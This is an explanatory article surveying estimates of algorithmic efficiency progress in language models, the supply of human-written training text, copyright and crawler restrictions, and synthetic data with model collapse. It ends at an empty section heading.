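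*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured progress with tests of ability instead of loss. It placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to software, with a central estimate of 6-fold a year. The estimate depended heavily on the generation used. Llama 2 implied 4-fold a year and Llama 3.1 implied 20-fold, because capability rose less with compute in the newer family, which left more of the improvement to be attributed to software. Across all three generations, the range ran from no gain to 50-fold.

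The highest serious estimate comes from a simpler method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. Across these lines, the compute needed falls by a median of 16-fold a year and an average, weighted by the author's judgement, of about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

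These rates measure how fast developers catch up, which distillation makes easier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual accounts then count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Rates estimated from only a few models can also be extremely high. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

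Anson Ho, lead author on both studies above, discusses these problems in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess, including training after pretraining, is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the models are. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at 10-fold a year it should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

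### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing efficiency through ablation experiments. They reversed improvements to a small Transformer one at a time, such as changes to the optimiser or to how the network tracks word order, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold at this small scale. Adding generous estimates from other papers for better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brings the total to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate is about 290 times as large.

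The two curves above suggest that much of the gap comes from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM growing with compute. The Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with roughly 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute to match it. At a loss of 4.4, which takes the Transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needs 29 times as much. (An earlier version of the paper gave these ratios as 6.3 and 26.) The advantage grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. With these exponents, ten times more compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger.

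This means that measured software progress can continue even when software stops improving. If a laboratory had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, then stopped improving its software but kept buying chips, an analyst comparing its models with LSTMs would measure a larger efficiency gain every year. The analyst might conclude that the laboratory was still finding better algorithms. Byrnes uses a similar thought experiment to argue that the 8-month halving time is largely a result of the method used to estimate it.

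Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold. Correcting Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data contributes another 3.7-fold, and this gain also increases with scale at large budgets. Everything else contributes about 2.6-fold.

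Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses figures from the earlier version of the paper to estimate how progress would have differed if compute had stayed the same. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from one change, the switch to the Transformer.

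These figures are weak because they extrapolate far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. According to Anson Ho, the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Even the 29-fold advantage seems to require some extrapolation of the LSTM's curve, which would reach that loss only near 10^18 FLOP. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues fixed the curves' values at 10^16 FLOP and made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Their headline total has also fallen, from over 20,000 in the earlier version to 6,930 in the abstract they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and then to 3,360.

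The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since the fitted exponents differ by far more than their statistical error. Better tuning might still improve the LSTM's curve, because hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. On the other hand, Forethought argues that the paper may understate scale dependence because the paper treats mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network, as a constant 2-fold gain. Two other studies found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP, and in both the gain grew with compute.

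### The case for data

Better data, as well as scale dependence, could explain the missing efficiency. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, and Anson Ho considers his the best argument for that view. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection, but now they filter and rewrite their text, add synthetic data, and aim much of it at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay a great deal for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge points to Microsoft's small Phi models, which got unusually good results from data of this kind. That fits an estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, compared with 2.3 times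 for DeepSeek's.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the contributions of data and algorithms directly by training every year's model recipe from 2019 to 2025 on every year's data. They used one public recipe and one public body of text for each year, with up to 10^19 FLOP per model. They compared the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses on different training texts are not comparable. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while the same switch in recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

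This is good evidence for Millidge's view at small scale, but Patel and Han themselves doubt that it carries over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so junk in its training text harms it, while a large one can absorb far more text of mixed quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on many times. Forethought cites a finding that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter the text.

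Some apparent gains from data may come from using it better. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach, who led the scaling experiments, examines Karpathy's copies of GPT-2. Karpathy matched the largest version on one benchmark with less than a third of the training tokens, and the smallest with less than a tenth. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same text ten times or more, so fresh text of the old quality would have given some of the reduction in tokens. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality alone at 2- to 4-fold. He also suspects that the newer text, a selection of educational web pages, happens to resemble the benchmark's questions. He finds Millidge's view more plausible for benchmarks that test a specialised skill, such as advanced mathematics.

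To separate algorithmic progress from improvements in data, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Every entrant uses the same text, and every record-setting entry is documented. He estimates that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. Byrnes argues that better data also cannot explain much of Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, because they measured how well models predict old, fixed collections of text, and training on excellent mathematics problems, for example, does little to help a model predict Wikipedia.

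Another reply is that some data has no value until someone invents a use for it. Byrnes had listed reinforcement learning on checkable tasks separately from gains in efficiency. One of his readers objected that this method is algorithmic progress, and that the tasks laboratories now buy for it would have been useless before it existed. The reader also cited AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its algorithm generated its training data, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two deserves credit. The method also depends on the data, since a laboratory can't use it without tasks.

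### Why the shares do not add up

Suppose software becomes 10 times more efficient while physical compute grows 100-fold, so effective compute grows from 1 unit to 1,000. Better software alone would have added 9 units, and more compute alone would have added 99. The other 891 units required both, and there is no arithmetical basis for crediting them to one or the other.

Analysts can still divide the credit between software and compute, but the shares depend on the method they choose. Suppose software improved tenfold and compute a hundredfold, for a combined gain of a thousandfold. On a logarithmic scale, software gets a third of the credit and compute two thirds, because software contributed one factor of ten and compute two. Another method, the Shapley value, averages what each input adds across every possible order of adding them. Software adds 9 units if it comes first (from 1 to 10)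 and 900 if it comes second (from 100 to 1,000). The average is 454.5, which is 45% of the total growth of 999.

In the 2024 estimates, software's share of progress depends on how it is measured. The 22,000-fold gain from software was about 42% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But when Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to explain the improvement in prediction from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they attributed only 19% to software and the rest to larger models and datasets. Across all the pairs of models they compared, software's share was between 5% and 40%.

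Even the assumption that software multiplies compute may be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the usual formula, capability = A × T, with an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Under the alternative, with T at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million, and the whole gain appears to come from compute, even though the better algorithms made it possible. Nobody believes that real training works exactly like this, but scale-dependent algorithms are a milder case of it.

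Much of the work on models has a similar effect. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make huge training runs possible by preventing failures that appear only as models and clusters grow. Figures that another reader sent to Byrnes show how easily a FLOP count can hide this work. A 2019 system used 30% of a single chip's top speed, while Meta's Llama 4 used 39% across 32,000 chips in 2025. Utilisation changed little, but keeping it from collapsing took years of engineering. Measured in FLOP, all the growth between the two runs counts as compute.

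The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold.

### Reaching the frontier and catching up with it

Different inputs matter for setting a record and for matching an old one. Mertens and colleagues studied the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam. They fitted the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) to each model's training compute, release period and developer. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Improvements shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase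 in compute, or about 0.7 in log-odds. The best models' compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which added about 2.9. They attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

Software mattered far more for less capable models. The compute needed to score 15%, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

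The result for the frontier may already be out of date. The latest model to set a record in the data was GPT-4.5, which was unusually large and inefficient. The formula for compute also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out most of what makes reasoning models good. Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

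| Source | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments with each year's public recipes and data | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach | Training contest with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Losses of 231 models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
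| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Judgement, including training after pretraining | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach an existing capability | 16-fold (median) or 60-fold (weighted mean) |

The controlled experiments give the lowest rates of software progress, partly because they leave out reinforcement learning, distillation and any gain that appears only in large models. The surveys of released models include more of these gains, but they also count training aimed at the benchmarks, and it is hard to separate the effect of software in them from that of the compute that grew alongside it. The true rate for today's models could be well above the experimental estimates and well below MIRI's average.

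Even if efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year, a given capability would need about a tenth of the compute after five years. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing could probably expect roughly this rate in pretraining for a while. Assuming 10-fold a year, as some forecasts of self-accelerating AI research might, would be less safe because part of that rate may depend on growing compute and on data that the laboratory would still have to find.

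## Is the supply of human-written text running out?

A laboratory that follows the 20-to-1 ratio and increases its training compute fivefold each year needs about 2.2 times more text every year, because the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. The public web grows by a few per cent a year. Researchers at Epoch AI have twice estimated when the largest training sets will match the amount of usable text that people have published. Their central estimate was 2024 the first time and 2028 the second.

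### Counting the text on the web

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, started from the pages that a search engine can find. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page in Common Crawl, a free web archive used in most open training sets, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion and an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

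They then made two adjustments. Much web text is too poor to be worth training on, so they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without hurting performance much. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which they treated as multiplying the stock by three to five. The adjustments nearly cancel, giving about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This effective total counts repeated use of the same text. At the middle of the quality range, the web holds only about 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable text, which developers would have to train on several times.

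As a check, Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the amount of text from the number of internet users and how much each one writes. They put uploads in 2024 at between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens, and the whole web, including pages no search engine can reach, at about 3,100 trillion, which they treated as an upper bound.

They found that language models' training sets had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2010, and that the largest had reached about 10 trillion tokens. On that trend, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, in 2028. A second projection, based on the expected growth in compute and the 20-to-1 ratio, showed slower growth after about 2030. Weighting the two projections equally, they estimated a median date of 2028 for full use of the stock, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

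This range of dates is fairly narrow, even though the stock could be three times smaller or larger, because demand grows so quickly. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, finding twice as much text postpones the date by less than ten months, and finding ten times as much by about two and a half years.

### Why the first forecast was too early

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected developers to use up high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In that version, they put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between filtered web pages and curated collections such as books and scientific papers. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so developers passed that limit roughly when predicted, but they kept finding text worth using.

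In 2023, Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this raised the estimated stock about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed the same year that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five. Together, these findings raise it from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 trillion and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the rise to 300 trillion.

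Neither finding added text to the web, but the supply of "high-quality text" grew because the term had meant text that developers knew how to use well, and their methods improved. The 2028 date could move for the same reason. The 2022 forecasters themselves called their assumption of no major innovation in data efficiency unrealistic, and Epoch AI staff, when polled, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

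### What recent models trained on

Among the models with published figures, training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for V4-Pro, which DeepSeek released in April 2026. That is 2.2 times as much as Llama 3 two years earlier, or about 1.5-fold growth a year, though two models are weak evidence of a trend. If training sets kept growing at that rate from DeepSeek's figure, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031, late in the forecast range.

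Other recent models were trained on far less data. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 8.2 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic. *Motif 3* (2026), on another Korean model, gives 12.5 trillion, but Motif's tokeniser fits more text into each token. With the tokenisers of comparable models, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens. A difference of a few trillion tokens between models may therefore reflect their tokenisers more than the amount of text used.

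Token counts can also include text that people didn't write. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists about 21.6 terabytes of training data. About a quarter is web and question-answering text, and the rest includes mathematical solutions, programming tasks, planning, games and rewritten text. A training set can evidently keep growing after its human-written part stops growing. More of the web itself is also machine-written than before. To reduce the risk that training on such text will degrade its models, DeepSeek filters out pages that look mass-produced or built from templates.

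It is harder to tell how much text the leading closed models were trained on. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the official form offers only three size ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all fall into that range, according to *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. So does SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters. The size range therefore can't show whether any of these companies has already trained on, for example, 100 trillion tokens.

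Open models also provide only partial evidence. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases of models with downloadable weights. Developers gave the amount of data for 37 releases, but an adequate breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. DeepSeek's disclosure score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over successive releases.

### How large a training run the text could support

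The limit on text translates into a limit on compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and the usual rule gives the compute:

6 × (15 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so the limit is about 540 times higher. If pretraining compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model would have reached the limit in early 2027. But OpenAI did not keep up that growth with GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, which is still only a twenty-seventh of the limit. A laboratory that pretrained at 10^27 FLOP could keep growing its compute fivefold a year for about two more years before it ran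 out of text.

Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to August 2026 shows the record for training compute still growing exponentially. But a growing share of training compute goes to reinforcement learning, which needs tasks and ways to check the results more than it needs web pages. Pretraining compute is therefore the relevant measure for the supply of text.

The 20-to-1 ratio also makes the limit look more distant than it is, because developers now train smaller models on more text. Training on D tokens at r tokens per parameter takes 6 × D²/r FLOP, so a developer that uses a ratio five times higher exhausts the same text with a fifth of the compute.

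| Tokens per active parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Active parameters at 300 trillion tokens | Compute at the limit (FLOP) | How much sooner, at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | – |
| 100 | Five times Chinchilla's ratio | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1 year |
| 214 | Llama 3-70B | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 years |
| 673 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 446 billion | 8.0 × 10^26 | 2.2 years |

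Villalobos and colleagues found the same one-year difference for the second row, with the stock fully used in 2027. Their model of developers' profits also allowed for a ratio a hundred times Chinchilla's, which moved the date to 2025. No published evidence suggests that anyone trained a frontier model at that ratio.

Sparse models have the same effect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token. It was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio, but 673 per active parameter. Compute depends on the active parameters, so training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model with the same compute budget and 20 tokens per parameter would have used 5.7 trillion tokens, about a sixth as many. A laboratory that adopts a sparse design to save compute because chips are scarce will therefore run out of text at a smaller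 compute budget than it would with a dense one.

Once text runs out, developers can also make models larger while keeping the data fixed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could provide gains equivalent to up to a further hundredfold increase in compute before it stops helping. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.843 for the run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP and 1.830 for an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 trillion tokens, compared with 1.82 for a perfect predictor. If the formula held that far, the model from that run would already have learned nearly everything that pretraining on such text can teach. However, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs that used at least 45,000 times less compute, and small differences in loss have mattered a good deal before.

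### Training on the same text repeatedly

For years, developers of large models mostly trained on each text once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that about four passes over a text were nearly as good as one pass over four times as much text, and that further passes added less and less. In the formula they fitted, extra passes could never make a model worse. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the fit excluded most of the runs in which repetition did harm.

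The harm comes from overfitting. A model that sees the same passages many times begins to memorise them, and its predictions for new text get worse. Lovelace and colleagues (2026) proposed a scaling law with a penalty for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of passes over them. The first three terms come from the Chinchilla formula, with U × R as the total number of training tokens. The last term is the penalty, which is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes or a larger model, and shrinks with more distinct text. P, δ, γ and κ are fitted constants.

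Under the formula, extra compute can make a model worse when the amount of text is fixed, because a laboratory can use it only on a larger model or more passes over the text, and both raise the penalty. For 100 million tokens, the loss is lowest at around 10^18 FLOP and rises beyond that.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute unlimited. They took 200 million tokens of web text and first tried the usual methods. Too many passes made the model worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then turned up weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the data keeps pushing it up, so strong weight decay makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. The best value for their larger models was 3.2, more than 30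 times the customary 0.1. With that setting, larger models were again better. For a model with N billion parameters, the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

so no single model trained this way would get below 3.43, whatever its size.

To get below that, Kim and colleagues trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the predicted limit for one infinitely large model. They estimated that, with unlimited compute, combining stronger weight decay, larger models and larger ensembles would match the best result of the usual recipe with 5.17 times less data. Nobody can build the infinite ensemble that this figure describes, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of that ensemble's gain.

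Baron and colleagues worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size, passes over the data and ensemble members, and how to adjust weight decay and step size as each of these grows. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and less than 3.20 at 10^20, and its loss was still falling. In related work, *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) saved many versions of a model during one long run, trained each to imitate the one before, and combined the best. With 960 passes over 100 million tokens, they matched what an ordinary recipe would achieve with about 12.9 times more text.

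These experiments are very small. A hundred million tokens is about 80 million words, or roughly a thousand novels, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 330,000 times as much. Baron and colleagues' largest model had 398 million parameters. Kim and colleagues expect their saving to persist with more text, but they are extrapolating from small runs.

There is another reason to doubt that a frontier laboratory could use all of these savings soon. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second ensemble member is worth its compute once the budget exceeds about 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of tokens. For 100 million tokens, that is 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP, about 7,000 times the budget implied by the 20-to-1 ratio. For DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, it is 6.8 × 10^29 FLOP, about 70,000 times the compute used to train V4-Pro. An extrapolation that long could easily be wrong by a factor of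 a hundred, but ensembling would still be out of reach for a developer with that much text. Such methods suit laboratories with far more compute relative to their text than DeepSeek has.

Data-saving methods look more useful where distinct text is already scarce. On a collection of mathematical web pages, Kim and colleagues' ensembles did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with all 73 billion, a 17.5-fold saving. Text is also scarce for some languages and periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. The project gathered 3.1 billion words, and the supply can grow only if more text from the period is scanned. That was enough to train a model of 349 million parameters at about 19 distinct tokens per parameter, but the larger models in the series had to train on repeated text.

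### Blocked crawlers, lawsuits and licences

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts public text, whether or not its owners allow developers to train on it. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, to stay away, but the file can't block them. Anthropic says its crawler follows these instructions and does not enter pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*.

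Many sites began to make such requests once chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text from 2019. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of its text, but 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Even if developers lost 28% of all usable text, they would reach the limit only four or five months sooner, because their demand for text is growing so fast. The greater loss is in quality and freshness. A developer with archives from before a newspaper blocked crawlers still has the articles in them, but may not be able to add new ones.

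American courts had given developers a partial victory by the middle of 2025. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case the same month as Alsup's ruling, largely because the authors had offered little evidence of harm to their sales, and he suggested that better-prepared plaintiffs might often win. Neither ruling binds other courts. Websites have also sued, including Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments.

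The settlement was compensation for piracy, not a licence fee, but it gives a sense of scale. If a typical book has 100,000 tokens, Anthropic paid about three cents per token for some 50 billion tokens. At that rate, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would cost about $1 trillion. No developer could pay anything like that rate for a whole pretraining set, so pretraining at today's scale depends on most text remaining free or nearly free to use.

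In Europe, the training-data summaries are meant to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, though developers have another year to file for models that were on the market before August 2025. A few days later, AIAL, a group that studies AI accountability, reported on the first results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The form asks developers which web domains they have crawled, but none had named specific sites. Some had not identified their crawlers either, so site owners cannot block them by name. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra among the models with missing summaries.

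Developers increasingly have data sources that others lack. DeepSeek (2026) reports that it pretrained V4 on public web text and datasets licensed from third parties. Meta, OpenAI and xAI state in their European filings that they use licensed data, private data from third parties and data from their own users. The makers of the open Swiss model Apertus, by contrast, used only public datasets and ran no crawler of their own. If more websites restrict access to their text, the companies with money, old archives and many users will lose the least.

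The largest reserve of human writing is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, and that adding both to the indexed web would delay the limit by about a year and a half. They doubt this will happen on a large scale. Training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, much of the writing is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies each hold only part of it, so no single laboratory could train on all of it.

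## Can developers make or buy the data they lack?

A developer that has used up the public web can have models write more text, train on models' successful attempts at tasks, pay experts for examples, or obtain the records that companies and users create as they work. Prices vary widely. Nvidia researcher Eric Tramel (2026) estimates in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that a small model can rewrite a billion tokens of web text for $14 to $35. A single task for reinforcement learning usually costs $200 to $2,000, according to people in the industry whom Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI.

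### Text rewritten by a model

To make rewritten text for training, a developer gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form, such as an encyclopedia article. In Tramel's example, the model rewords a sentence about California's electricity in 2019 but keeps the total and the share from solar power.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested synthetic data by training more than 1,000 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages either as clear, well-organised prose or as questions and answers. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. But models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on web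 text alone, at larger data budgets. The best share of rewritten text was around 30%.

It is unclear why the mix works so well. The rewritten text used a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web pages and was no closer to the texts in the test, so the researchers suspect a trade-off between quality and variety. The web pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so a developer that already filters its text would probably gain less. Rewritten text also looked less useful for larger models.

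Rewriting is cheap because it needs only inference, at about two operations per parameter for each token. Tramel considers a 12-billion-parameter model that writes 1.9 trillion tokens:

2 × (12 × 10^9) × (1.9 × 10^12) = 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens that includes them. The rewriting model can be small. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better and sometimes did worse. At Tramel's price, rewriting all of the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable web text once would cost only $1.4 million to $3.5 million.

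Developers already make training data on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens. Its developers generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the training mix, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web text.

Rewriting adds few new facts, so its benefits run out. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 200 million tokens of web text and had a model rewrite every document up to 32 times. This worked as well as having 1.48 times more real text, but the improvement had nearly stopped by 32 versions. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original document raised it to 1.80. These gains may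 partly reflect what the rewriting model had learned from its own, far larger training set, although Kim and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain them.

### Invented text and model collapse

A model can also write text given only a topic. Microsoft's Phi-1 (2023) trained on about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material and solved 50.6% of the problems in a standard programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. Phi-4 (2024) trained on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, which made up 40% of its training data. Tramel doubts that this method can supply the trillions of tokens that frontier models need. Nobody can list everything a model should know, and text written from a list leaves out abilities that users take for granted.

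Kang and colleagues also tried invented text, using a model to write textbook chapters around keywords from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters had notably higher error than models trained on web text. When the chapters made up one third of the training data, models overtook those trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but when the chapters made up two thirds, models did worse.

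The researchers see signs here of model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from the output of other models. The models gradually lose rare topics but keep common ones. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare plant. If a model generates a thousand documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none of them mentions the plant. If so, the successor never learns about it, and neither does any later model that trains only on its predecessor's output.

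*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follow a bell curve. If every generation trains only on samples from the one before, the expected distance between the last model's distribution and the original one is at least

1 − exp(−T² × d / (128π × n))

Here T is the number of generations, d is the effective dimension of the data, and n is the smallest number of samples that any generation trains on. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. More samples slow the decline, but keeping the bound the same over twice as many generations takes four times as many samples. The work recommends keeping some real data instead, and argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

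Researchers disagree about how much protection real data gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that, in a simple statistical model, error stays bounded if developers keep all the earlier data and add synthetic data to it, but it also cites work arguing that this only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that a synthetic share of just 0.1% can stop a model from improving with more data. Kang and colleagues reply that such results come from highly simplified models and small experiments, such as one that trained a 124-million-parameter model on simple stories. Rewritten text caused no decline in their own experiments, but they studied only one generation, so they could not see damage that builds up over many.

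Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A developer that has run out of text doesn't have that much natural data, so a model trained on a mixture of natural and synthetic data could meet this definition and still be the best option available. The clearest danger is in replacing human text altogether, which a laboratory can avoid by keeping its archives.

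### How an environment turns compute into data

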